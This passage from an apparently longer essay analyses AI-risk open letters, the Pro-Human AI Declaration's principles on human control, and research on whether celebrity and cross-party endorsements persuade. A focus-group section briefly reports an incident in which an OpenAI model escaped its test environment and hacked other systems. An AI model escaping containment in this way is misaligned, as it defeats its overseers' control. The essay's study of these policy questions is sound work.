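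Later signature counts conflict. On June 17, 2026, the Future of Life Institute's index of open letters showed 134,015 signatures for the statement. On July 26, the statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Someone would have noticed if tens of thousands of people had withdrawn their names in five weeks. The index may have included names that staff had not yet checked or that partners had collected, or one of the pages may have been out of date. The institute says it confirms signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them.

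The lower total is safer to cite, and it is more than twice the 31,000 who signed the 2023 pause letter. If the lower total is right, about nine in ten signers joined within ten days of the launch, while the story was in the news, but if the higher total is right, the number of signers doubled after that. The campaign's momentum will be unclear until the institute explains why the totals differ.

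### Thin agreement

Thin agreement is agreement on a short demand among people whose reasons and further aims differ. Suppose a town council plans a road through a wood. A birdwatcher objects because of the owls, a homeowner because of the noise and a taxpayer because of the cost, and all three sign a petition against it. The council then offers to put the road in a tunnel. The birdwatcher and the homeowner are pleased, but the taxpayer is even more opposed because a tunnel costs more. All three sincerely opposed the original road, but the council could not learn from their petition what they would accept instead.

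The comments that signers gave the institute show the same pattern. Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a modest requirement for adequate safety measures, given that the technology's own developers thought it had a significant chance of causing human extinction. Bengio wrote about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Both accept, at least in these comments, that someone might build superintelligence one day.

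Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". The historian Yuval Noah Harari also thought it unnecessary, and Fry saw no need to reach for "a frontier too far". If scientists agreed on a safe design, Russell would have the safeguard he asked for, but Moore might well still object.

Gordon-Levitt was instead angry about how companies use AI. He asked whether it needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising, and claimed that this was what the companies meant by superintelligence. In the preamble, the word means something else. The abuse he described is real, but a company could do everything on his list with models far below the statement's threshold, and the prohibition would not stop it. The actors' union had similarly argued for SB 1047 by citing fake nude images, a real abuse that the bill would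 hardly have addressed.

Prince Harry's comment is so general that an AI executive could comfortably say the same. He wrote that the test of progress would be "how wisely we steer", not speed. Robinson wrote about human rights and inequality, and Kim about "morally informed parameters". Hardin's release has no comment from Bannon or Beck, though it names them near the top.

The signers also share a hope for beneficial AI, which the thirty-word statement does not mention. Moore and Gordon-Levitt both want AI that helps cure diseases, Harari wants controllable tools that help people now, and Robinson sees "extraordinary promise" in the technology. They are therefore hard to dismiss as opponents of AI in general. But the organizers chose which comments to publish, and their preamble opens by praising AI tools, so the similarity may partly reflect their selection.

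Some people signed even though they knew the signers agreed on little. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, would have written a different statement. He signed this one because he did not want small differences to divide allies, and Mowshowitz felt the same way. They had a point, since a coalition will be small if its members must share the same reasons.

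### Is the demand too vague?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI earlier in 2025, thought the statement silly and counterproductive. He argued that if countries did not coordinate, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, so a ban in one country would mostly affect who built it first. A real ban would require a global body able to stop any company or government, and presumably to inspect data centers in countries that distrust one another. Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange and disagreed with Ball, sums up the fear as one of a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Ball complained that people had signed without considering any of this, because a workable version "would not feel nice to sign".

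He also objected to the conditions. He said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he could not see "how existing research could really proceed, in practice" under a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe. The problem is real, because scientists need evidence before they can agree that superintelligence is safe, and the most telling evidence might come from systems just short of it. If the ban covers those systems, scientists may never reach a consensus, but exempting them would let companies approach the threshold and call it safety research.

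Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further than Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That description is hard to reconcile with the text. It is also odd because Krishnan, as Mowshowitz pointed out, did not expect even AGI any time soon. If his forecast is right, the prohibition would forbid nothing for years, unless regulators interpreted it to cover much weaker systems.

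Defenders of the statement replied that it was never meant to be a policy. Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, argued that people may declare a value before they know how to put it into practice. He said the declaration makes it common knowledge that many people care, and plans can follow. Tegmark compared the statement to calls to ban child labor, which came before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Others doubted that a ban would need a world authority to enforce it, since governments already forbid unsafe technologies without one.

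Ball answered that child labor was far easier to restrict, and he was right. A country that takes children out of its own mines helps those children whatever its neighbors do, but giving up superintelligence alone doesn't remove the danger if another country builds it. That affects whether a ban would work, but people can reasonably call for one before they know whether it would. Ball also preferred practical, incremental work to grand demands, but a legislator can still do that work after signing the statement.

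The preamble supports the defenders' account of the statement's purpose, since its stated aim is to "create common knowledge" of opposition to a rush. The word "prohibition" counts against them, because people who sign a demand for one can expect questions about how it would work. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety had asked only that the risk of extinction be "a global priority", a phrase that commits nobody to any law.

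Events have since given Alexander some support. In September 2026, Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* reported that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced one in the United States. Miotti runs the campaign group ControlAI, which had shared its own draft with congressional offices of both parties. These plans followed within a year, although they may have been written for other reasons.

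Miotti's proposal also supports part of Ball's argument. He wants the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world, because a national ban would not be enough. He would start with bilateral agreements, which are far from a single unchecked global organization. But a government can't deter an unwilling rival without some way to punish it.

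Miotti's definition also differs from the institute's. He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, scientists can never agree that it is controllable, and a conditional ban becomes permanent.

He cites the 2025 signatures, including Bannon's, Mullen's and Rice's, as evidence of growing momentum for an international ban. But the statement's supporters have defended it as a mere show of agreement that committed nobody to a policy. If they are right, Mullen's signature is evidence that he opposes a rush to superintelligence, but not that he would let foreign inspectors into American data centers or threaten a country that refused them. Russell, who denied that he was asking for a ban in the usual sense, could reasonably object to being counted as a supporter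 of one. Advocates who want to use the list to promote a bill will have to ask the signers whether they support it.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute soon tried to get a similar coalition to agree on more than one sentence. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, relaying a report from The Verge, reports that about 90 political, religious and community leaders gathered at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. The organizers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. They had invited people from the industry to their 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, but Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, thought corporate influence had dominated such discussions.

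The participants drafted the text at earlier workshops and finalized it in New Orleans, where they met from January 26 to 28, 2026. The institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. It has 33 principles in five groups: human control, concentration of power, the protection of human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies. The institute also gives the total as 33, but TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, an AFP report, gives it as 34.

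Several of the principles are specific enough to become law. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. No AI system could become a legal person. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. Other principles are mostly aspirations, such as the one that AI companies should prioritize "creating authentic value".

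The third principle repeats the October 2025 demand, except that scientists must now agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the earlier text had "will be done". The new condition is weaker, since a consensus that a safe method exists would meet it even if nobody trusted the companies to use it. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this or were just tidying the sentence.

Two neighboring principles better address Ball's objections. One rules out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A regulator could test for some of these abilities in systems well short of superintelligence, so this principle provides the kind of warning sign that the 2025 statement lacked. The other calls for independent overseers who review highly autonomous systems before development and have "genuine authority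 to understand, prohibit, and override". This partly addresses enforcement, but the overseers would somewhat resemble the powerful body Ball feared. The declaration does not specify who would appoint them or how their authority would extend to other countries.

Backers on the left include the American Federation of Teachers and its president, Randi Weingarten, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO labor federation, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Those on the right include Bannon, Beck, the Institute for Family Studies and Ryan T. Anderson, who heads the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center. Moore, Kim, Rice, Bengio, Russell and Gordon-Levitt signed again. SAG-AFTRA signed as an organization, which ties performers' labor concerns to the superintelligence demand more formally than the union's lobbying for SB 1047 did. Attack of the Fanboy also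 mentions the Writers Guild, but the guild is not on the declaration's own list of organizations.

These names are more impressive than the length of the lists. At least 19 of the individual endorsers work for the Future of Life Institute. The organizations include a travel website, a sports photography business and a research network on extraterrestrial intelligence, and a few organizations appear twice.

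Some of the most famous signers of the 2025 statement seem not to have joined the pro-human coalition, at least at first. Hardin's (2026) announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, does not mention Hinton, Prince Harry, Wozniak or Fry, and it would surely have named them if they had signed. They may have disliked some of the 33 principles, or the institute may have been looking for organizations with members this time. The Mainstream (2026) reports that Mullen did sign, and quotes Tegmark on the common ground: "What they agree on, of course, is that they're all human."

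The backers' agreement was deliberately loose. In the downloadable version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. Project Liberty Institute, which works on who controls data and technology, added a note to its signature saying that the provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive would need more work. Liability, which Meta had also fought over in SB 1047, can cost companies a lot of money. The Future of Life Institute had excluded those companies from the discussions, and teachers, pastors and broadcasters can agree fairly easily on duties that will fall on someone else.

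A longer text also let each group find its own concerns in it. Religious conservatives got principles on family and faith communities, unions and progressives got shared prosperity and limits on monopolies, and both could support the protection of children. The two sides explained the document very differently. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". *Pro Human Declaration*, the page where Ekō is trying to collect a million signatures for the text, blames Musk, Altman and other billionaires who it says want to get richer. Both sides blame the technology companies and their allies in government, but the conservatives are defending a religious idea of the family, while the unions and progressives want to redistribute wealth and power.

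Joe Allen, a former correspondent on Bannon's *War Room* who co-founded the group Humans First, was surprised by the political range at the meeting, but people agreed quickly on safety. In Pplware's *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA*, he says the signers range from reasonable techno-optimists to near-Luddites like himself, and he calls the text a painstaking consensus. Such a group can probably stay united in demanding labels on AI-generated content or tests for children's chatbots, which optimists and Luddites can want equally, but it would have more trouble agreeing on how much AI there should be once chatbots pass the tests.

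The Future of Life Institute has fierce critics in Silicon Valley and the White House, who AFP reports describe its efforts as doomerism that will slow innovation and help China. Some of the declaration's backers have begun to organize. The Pro-Human AI Coalition claims more than 50 member organizations on four continents, and its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. Its chief executive is Tomicah Tillemann, who signed the declaration as president of Project Liberty Institute. The coalition's work now includes coordinating policy, so he will have to deal with the details of liability that his institute had put off.

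## Whether a famous person's endorsement changes minds

The organizers of the AI letters recruited broadcasters, actors and royals to reach people whom scientists had not. But reaching people may not change their minds or lead them to act. A woman who sees a headline about Prince Harry and superintelligence may notice only that Harry is in the news. If she reads the article, she may learn what superintelligence is and still find the danger far-fetched. Or she may come to agree with him and never do anything about it.

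### Four effects

An endorsement can draw attention, inform, persuade or lead to action. Attention is the easiest to measure, because researchers can count news stories, searches and shares. They have to quiz people to find out whether they learned anything. Persuasion is harder to measure, since an actor's fans may have agreed with him all along. Researchers need to compare people who saw his endorsement with similar people who didn't, preferably by choosing at random who sees it. Votes, donations and calls to a governor's office leave records, but the records rarely show why anyone acted.

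Asking people whether celebrities sway them doesn't work well. *Do celebrity endorsements make a difference?* (Longoria 2024) reports that 19 percent of young people admit an endorsement might sway them, but others may be swayable without knowing it or wanting to say so. *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (Garthwaite and Moore 2012) cites a Pew poll about Oprah Winfrey's support for Barack Obama in 2007, in which 69 percent said it would not affect their own vote but 60 percent thought it would help him. Both answers could be right, because swaying a minority would have been enough to help. They also fit people's tendency to think others are easier to influence than they are.

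### Attention and information

The best evidence on attention comes from a Twitter campaign for vaccination that Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran in Indonesia in 2015 and 2016 and described in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (2023). They recruited 37 celebrities, including musicians, actors and television personalities, and nine organizations, with about 11 million followers between them. They also recruited 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students. Everyone let an app post messages from their account, chosen at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved.

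A singer's message gets more reactions than a student's because more people see it. The researchers wanted to know whether her name adds anything beyond that, and they could test this because Twitter showed readers only who had written a message and who had last retweeted it. If the singer posts a message and her follower Budi retweets it, Budi's friend sees the singer's name. If a student posts the message, the singer retweets it, and Budi then retweets it, the friend sees only the student's name and Budi's, and doesn't know the singer was involved.

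In one experiment, messages that people saw through someone else's retweet got 72 percent more likes and retweets from them when the messages showed a celebrity's name than when they showed an ordinary user's. The people retweeting might have been choosier about what they passed on from ordinary users, so the researchers had some users retweet messages at random. The effect was at least as large in that group, but the group was too small to settle the matter.

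The celebrities' direct followers saw the famous name either way, but they reacted about three times as often when the celebrity seemed to have written the message. Together, the results imply that a message that would get 100 reactions without a celebrity would get about 172 if readers knew a celebrity supported it and about 301 if the celebrity appeared to be its author. Roughly two-thirds of the celebrity effect therefore came from apparent authorship. The celebrities had not actually written the messages, since the app posted for them and they could not edit the text.

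Signing an open letter is more like retweeting a message than writing one. On this evidence, Stephen Fry's own comment on the 2025 statement would have been shared more widely than his signature. Sharing a message also takes little effort, and many of the people who shared the vaccination messages probably favored vaccination already.

Attention may not last, either. *Celebrity adoption of charitable causes oversold* (2008) announced *Star Power*, a study of celebrity advocacy by the political scientist A. Trevor Thrall and his students. They argued that as the media fragment, "very few issues or people command the public's attention for long". *Celebrity Advocacy and Public Engagement* (Markham, 2014) treats the study as fairly strong evidence that celebrity advocacy does not work, but Thrall and his students expected campaigners to increasingly need celebrities to find and draw in particular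 audiences. The early rush of signatures on the 2025 statement may also have been a short burst of attention.

Alatas and colleagues also tested whether people had learned anything. They randomly chose which celebrities would post early, then surveyed 2,441 followers by phone before the rest began. Seeing about 15 more campaign messages over a month made a follower 21 percent more likely to have heard of the campaign's hashtag, but only about 8 percent of the people surveyed had heard of it. Followers who saw more messages were also 4 percent more likely to know that Indonesia made its own vaccines. About 58 percent of the sample knew this, so the gain was only two or three people in every hundred. The government wanted Muslims to know about the domestic vaccines because they were halal. Seeing more messages did not increase knowledge of three other factual topics.

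Even the small gain is uncertain. An early draft of the study, *When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019), reported a gain of 12 percent, three times the later figure.

A campaign about superintelligence would probably teach people less than one about vaccination. A vaccination message can include a fact, such as that the vaccine is free, and a ministry can vouch for it. The thirty-word 2025 statement contains a demand and two conditions but doesn't explain why anyone thinks the technology is dangerous. The Hollywood letter was more informative because it described the weapons and cyberattacks that worried people inside the companies.

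### Persuasion and action

A source cue is what people infer about a proposal from who supports it, rather than from the arguments for it. David J. Jackson of Bowling Green State University has studied such cues from entertainers since the 1990s. In 2005 he and a colleague, Darrow, reported that celebrity endorsements strengthened some opinions that Canadian college students already held and made unpopular statements more acceptable to them. The second result is encouraging for supporters of an unfamiliar cause, but students are young, and agreeing with a statement in a classroom has no consequences for them.

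A later study by Jackson found that a celebrity's endorsement can help or hurt a cause, depending on how people view the celebrity, according to PsyPost. Garthwaite and Moore describe a similar result from a field experiment in Pennsylvania, where Republicans became less likely to vote for two Democratic state legislative candidates after researchers told them that a liberal group had endorsed the pair. That endorser was an organization rather than a celebrity, but many people also dislike Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. A list that includes both men might repel two audiences or reassure them, depending partly on how people interpret agreement between political opponents.

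Garthwaite and Moore studied how Winfrey's endorsement of Obama affected votes. She endorsed him in May 2007, eight months before the first Democratic contest. She had never backed a candidate before, so people had become her fans for reasons other than her politics. Garthwaite and Moore measured her popularity in each county by subscriptions to her magazine and, as a second measure, by sales of the books she recommended. Sales of *Anna Karenina*, for example, rose from about 12,000 copies in the 12 weeks before she chose it for her book club to 643,000 in the 12 weeks after.

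They then compared counties, adjusting for race, gender, income and other factors. In states that held primaries, 10 percent higher circulation was associated with about 0.34 percentage points more of the vote for Obama, or 340 votes for every 100,000 cast. Turnout was also 0.06 points higher. They estimated that Winfrey brought him about a million votes over the whole contest, more than the gap between him and Hillary Clinton in the elections they studied.

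Existing political leanings don't seem to fully explain why Winfrey's readers supported Obama. Her magazine's circulation did not predict how he had done in his 2004 Illinois primary, how Democrats had done in recent Senate elections, or how liberal the local member of Congress was. Readers of similar magazines leaned, if anything, toward other candidates. Donations to Obama also rose more after the endorsement in counties where the magazine sold well. Subscriptions were not randomly assigned, so the counties may have differed in ways these checks missed, and the million votes are an extrapolation. Still, these results would be hard to explain if Winfrey's endorsement had no effect.

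The result carries over poorly to AI. Garthwaite and Moore studied Winfrey because they thought she was the celebrity most likely to have a measurable effect. Her followers could also act on her endorsement easily, by choosing between two Democrats. Northwestern University quotes Garthwaite's later view that the difference then was less about policy than about "who the people were". A talk-show host is better placed to vouch for a person she knows than for a computing threshold or a liability rule. Most people who read an AI letter also have no vote to cast on the issue. Californians could call Newsom's office about SB 1047, but some callers may never have heard of the Hollywood letter.

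Endorsements also fail. Obama lost the 2008 Massachusetts primary by 15 points despite endorsements from the governor and both senators, though he might have lost by more without them. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues found no effect of the campaign on whether people had their own children vaccinated. But their sample was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and few followers would have had a child due for a vaccine in those weeks. People who saw more of the campaign did report more vaccinations among neighbors, friends and relatives. The campaign may have led more families to vaccinate, or it may only have made people notice those who did.

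### Should an actor's opinion count?

Even if celebrities can influence people, there is an argument that on AI they shouldn't:

1. Actors know nothing special about AI.
2. Support from people who know nothing special about a subject is no evidence about it.
3. So an actor's support for limits on AI should move nobody.

The first premise is mostly true of the technology, since being famous doesn't teach anyone how a model will behave after training. But AI policy also raises questions that computer scientists can't answer for everyone else, such as how much danger is worth accepting for faster medical research. Neither actors nor engineers have special knowledge of that. An actor's signature isn't evidence of the scientific consensus that the 2025 statement calls for, but it counts toward public buy-in as much as anyone else's.

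A celebrity's signature can be evidence for a claim if the signer would be more likely to sign when the claim is true than when it is false. An actor who signs whatever his friends send him provides no evidence, because he would have signed either way. Suppose another actor reads the research and questions scientists first, and would sign 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Her signature is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so someone who had thought the chances were even should now put the probability that the danger is real at 75 percent.

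In practice, a celebrity's signature on an AI safety letter gives readers little evidence that its claims are true. Celebrities learn about AI risk from scientists, so readers who have already heard from those scientists learn almost nothing new from the signature. Readers also can't see how many celebrities declined. If organizers ask 60 actors and 50 agree, that is mildly impressive, but the published list would look the same if they had asked 5,000.

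The objection's conclusion is too broad, because an endorsement can influence people without changing their beliefs about AI. An actor who knows very little can still give people a good reason to spend ten minutes reading about AI, and a governor who hears from his donors learns what they care about, whether or not they are right. But the objection is largely correct about persuasion, since Pedro Pascal's signature on the Hollywood letter is not a good reason to expect an AI catastrophe.

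### Gordon-Levitt's shortcut

A celebrity can reply that he is only pointing to the experts, as Joseph Gordon-Levitt did in a New York Times video interview in October 2026. He was on his way to the United Nations, where he is the global advocate for human-centric digital governance. TheWrap quotes his opening: "Why listen to an actor? Don't listen to an actor." He told viewers to read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, look up Yoshua Bengio, and read posts by people who work on AI safety, policy and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He offered himself as "a shortcut" for anyone who didn't want to do all that reading, because he had done it.

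This answer is good but incomplete. Most viewers can't judge whether advanced AI is dangerous, but they can easily check whether Russell and Bengio think it is. The Hollywood letter took the same approach by citing the AI companies' own employees.

The problem is that the celebrity chooses which experts viewers hear from. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts are often skeptical of research on catastrophic risk. Russell and Bengio both signed the 2025 statement, so a viewer who consults only them will hear one side of the argument. Gordon-Levitt would have been a better guide if he had also named a researcher who disagrees with them.

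His own views also differ from those of the people he recommended. He said there was "real validity" to the fear that AI could exterminate humanity, "but that's not the thing that really worries me". He was more worried about the decline of democracy and empathy, companies that hope to take over the whole economy, and models trained to "hijack your intimacy". He said people should be concerned about those building AI, not scared of an AI. Russell, by contrast, had defended the 2025 statement by citing a significant chance of human extinction. A viewer who takes the shortcut will therefore end up with different worries from one who reads the book.

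Gordon-Levitt may be right about power and intimacy, and plenty of scholars study both. But Russell's and Bengio's authority on controlling advanced systems doesn't extend to his claims about democracy. He also argued that AI is "nothing but algorithmically recombined, human-produced data" and concluded that "it's us". This argument is weak because the source of a system's data doesn't settle what the system can do, and a machine trained entirely on human writing might still act in ways no human wanted.

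Gordon-Levitt was more careful about policy. According to Tom's Guide's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt warns the real AI threat isn’t killer robots*, he proposed paying people for the intellectual property and personal data that go into AI. When the interviewer asked how the slow-moving United Nations could make Silicon Valley follow its rules, he replied, to his credit, "I don't know the answer." He thought people would be glad to have started now even if an international framework took seven years. That is an awkward timetable for someone who signed the 2025 statement, because according to its preamble, companies are aiming for superintelligence within a decade.

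Pointing to experts may make a message spread less. Alatas and colleagues randomly added a source, such as a link to a health authority, to some messages, and those messages got 27 percent fewer retweets. They suggest that people pass on a message partly to show that they can recognize good information, and that a visible source removes that chance. The estimate was barely statistically significant. The study also measured how far the messages spread, not what readers learned from the sources, and a campaigner might accept fewer retweets if the remaining readers followed the link.

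The risks Gordon-Levitt talks about may suit a general audience better than extinction does. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test of AI messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. But people who hear about manipulative chatbots may end up wanting only rules for chatbots.

### Comparing messengers on AI

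The direct test would be to give people the same warning about advanced AI from a scientist, a company head, an actor, a pastor and a politician, and see whom they believe. As of October 2026, there was no known experiment of this kind, or a smaller one with celebrities or clergy.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came closest to testing whether a famous person's endorsement changes minds in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or a short text on AI and the environment. The text was either favorable or unfavorable, and named either a scientist or a news outlet as its source. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

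| Text | Change when the source was a scientist | Change when the source was a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavorable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text mattered a great deal, while its source hardly mattered. Across many other questions, the source clearly affected answers to only one, about refrigerators with AI features, and one such result could easily be chance. But the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on science. The experiment can't show whether the source would matter more if the messenger were a singer, or if the subject were human extinction rather than electricity use.

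In polls on trust, however, people rate some messengers far above others. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54 percent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 47 percent for the general public, 41 percent for state governments and 36 percent for Congress. Only 13 percent trusted the heads of AI companies a lot, and 34 percent did not trust them at all. In Fathom (2025), 56 percent trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50 percent trusted tech companies and 35 percent trusted the federal government. Tech companies may have done better than the heads of AI companies because people distrust a chief executive more readily than a company whose products they use.

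People can trust someone to make decisions without changing their minds when that person speaks, which may be why the scientist in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment did not have a clearer advantage. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that AI is not a polarized issue in the United States, but that Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A list of endorsers that includes only scientists may therefore do less well with one party.

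The consultancy Engagious saw a similar divide over company heads in the summer of 2026, when it played messages about AI risk to groups of liberals and conservatives who turned a dial to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

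These were focus groups, not a randomized experiment, and the consultants changed other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, they dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The incident may therefore not explain the whole result. The result is still plausible, because the credibility of a story about something that has already happened doesn't depend on the speaker's reputation, so an actor could tell it as well as an executive if he got it right.

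In the first round, participants had also supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch off an AI system in a crisis, all similar to measures that SB 1047's supporters wanted. If the wider public reacts the same way, a celebrity could help such a bill by making likely supporters aware of it, without persuading anyone that AI might end the world.

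## Whether agreement between political opponents persuades

Steve Bannon and Susan Rice agree on very little, and the Future of Life Institute advertised the fact when both signed the 2025 statement. Its staff evidently thought that one signature from each side was worth more than two from the same side. A cross-ideological coalition is a group of people who usually oppose each other politically and who back the same demand. The argument for building one runs roughly as follows:

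1. Support from an unexpected quarter tells people more about a proposal than support from its usual friends.
2. Signers from different camps reach different audiences.
3. A demand that both parties back does not become the property of either.
4. Legislators pay more attention to a coalition of unlike groups.
5. So a campaign gains more from a list that includes opponents than from an equally long list of allies.

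Bannon's endorsement can persuade people even if he knows nothing about AI, as long as they know what he normally supports and can tell that the endorsement is out of character.

### What a surprising signature is worth

Take a voter who has no idea whether a proposed law is good and puts the chance at 50 percent. She then learns that one politician supports it. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should now assign to the law's being good:

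(p × g) / (p × g + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is her starting probability, g is the chance that this politician would back the law if it were good, and b is the chance he would back it if it were bad. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Who signs | Backs good proposals | Backs bad proposals | Her belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habitual ally | 90% | 70% | 0.56 |
| A habitual opponent | 30% | 5% | 0.86 |
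| An opponent who dislikes technology companies | 30% | 20% | 0.60 |

The ally supports nearly everything her side proposes, so his signature barely changes her belief that a proposal is good. The opponent is six times as likely to sign a good proposal as a bad one. The strength of his signature as evidence depends only on that ratio, so it doesn't matter that he rejects most good proposals too. If both men sign, having decided separately, her belief rises to 0.89, only slightly higher than if the opponent had signed alone.

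AI letters may fall into the last row, because an opponent with a grudge against technology companies might sign almost anything that would hurt them. She then learns hardly more from his signature than from the ally's. Left and right both blamed those companies when explaining their support for the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Bannon's signature is probably stronger evidence than the last row suggests, though, because signing put him at odds with the president's AI advisers, and a man with only a mild grudge might have avoided that.

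The voter should also ask how the organizers found their opponent. The institute sought out people like Bannon and Beck. Suppose organizers approach 20 opponents who decide independently, each with the table's 30 percent chance of signing a good proposal and 5 percent chance of signing a bad one. At least one will almost certainly sign a good proposal, but there is also a 64 percent chance that at least one will sign a bad one. A voter who learns only that some opponent signed should therefore put the probability that the proposal is good at about 0.61.

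### Surprising newspapers and an unlikely senator

Voters seem to discount endorsements they expected. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspaper endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They first estimated how likely each newspaper was to endorse the Democrat, based on its ownership and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. They put the probability at 90 percent for the New York Times and 17 percent for the Dallas Morning News. They then used daily survey data on about 32,000 people to compare how a newspaper's readers planned to vote before and after it published its endorsement.

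Knight and Chiang found that the New York Times' endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 won over fewer than 1 percent of its readers, and the Dallas Morning News' endorsement of George W. Bush did no better. The Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times, whose endorsements that year were surprising, each won over about 3 percent. Brown University (2011) reported the same contrast when the study appeared in a journal. When Knight and Chiang treated all endorsements alike, surprising or not, they found no clear effect.

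The result is somewhat fragile. It weakened when the researchers allowed for each newspaper's readers drifting toward a candidate anyway, and it was no longer statistically significant when they judged a newspaper's leanings by the residents of its area instead of its readers. The study concerns people who had chosen to read the newspaper that surprised them, so it is a closer match for Glenn Beck's effect on his own listeners, who heard a conservative broadcaster ask for a ban on a technology, than for Bannon's effect on Democrats.

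*Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested the effect of hearing from a politician of the opposing party. It drew on Calvert's theoretical model, in which a biased adviser's advice is most useful when it goes against the adviser's bias. In May 2010, two months after Congress passed President Obama's health care reform, many Americans believed a rumor that the law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. Berinsky randomly assigned 1,701 adults to five groups. One group read nothing, and the other four read a news story containing the rumor. For three of those four, the story also included a correction from medical and retirees' associations. Two of those three also read a rebuttal from a politician who had helped draft the real provision. One group's rebuttal came from Senator Isakson, a Republican, and the other's from Representative Blumenauer,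 a Democrat.

The results below are for the 876 participants who passed two checks that they were paying attention.

| What participants read | Rejected the rumor | Supported the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 51% |
| The rumor alone | 46% | 42% |
| With the associations' correction | 60% | 46% |
| With the Republican's rebuttal added | 69% | 48% |
| With the Democrat's rebuttal added | 60% | 37% |

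The Republican was best at getting people to reject the rumor, among Democrats as well as Republicans. His lead over the Democrat in rejection of the rumor was small enough to be chance, but his lead in support for the reform probably was not. The same defense of Obama's law was therefore more persuasive when it came from a member of the party that opposed it.

The benefit did not last. Berinsky questioned many of the attentive participants again about a week later. Among those who had read the Republican's rebuttal, the share rejecting the rumor had fallen from 68 to 58 percent, compared with 57 percent among people who had read nothing.

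Isakson also had two advantages over most signers of an AI letter. He was correcting a false statement about a law, which anyone could check, and he knew the provision because he had worked on it. Whether to prohibit superintelligence is partly a question of values, and Bannon has no comparable knowledge of the subject. But reporters mostly ignored Republicans who corrected the rumor. Only 10 percent of the 52 evening news stories Berinsky examined included such a correction, whereas journalists covering the 2025 statement put its oddest pairs of names in their headlines.

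### The name a reader dislikes

Headlines that name a policy's political backers may reduce support for it. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Nicholson asked Americans during the 2008 presidential campaign about policies on immigration and housing foreclosures. Some participants read only a description of the policy, while others were also told that Barack Obama or John McCain supported it. Neither man's support persuaded voters in his own party, but it made voters in the other party less likely to favor the policy. Nicholson found the same pattern with President Bush, whose support lowered Democrats' approval of a policy without raising Republicans'.

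Obama and McCain held the same position on both policies, as Nicholson mentions in a later summary, *Polarizing Cues* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014), so both policies had the backing that a cross-ideological coalition tries to assemble. But each participant saw at most one name, and Democrats who read about McCain reacted as if the policy were McCain's. Someone who reads only that Bannon wants to ban superintelligence is in the same position. The experiments did not test whether also seeing Obama's name would have reassured the Democrats whom McCain's had put off.

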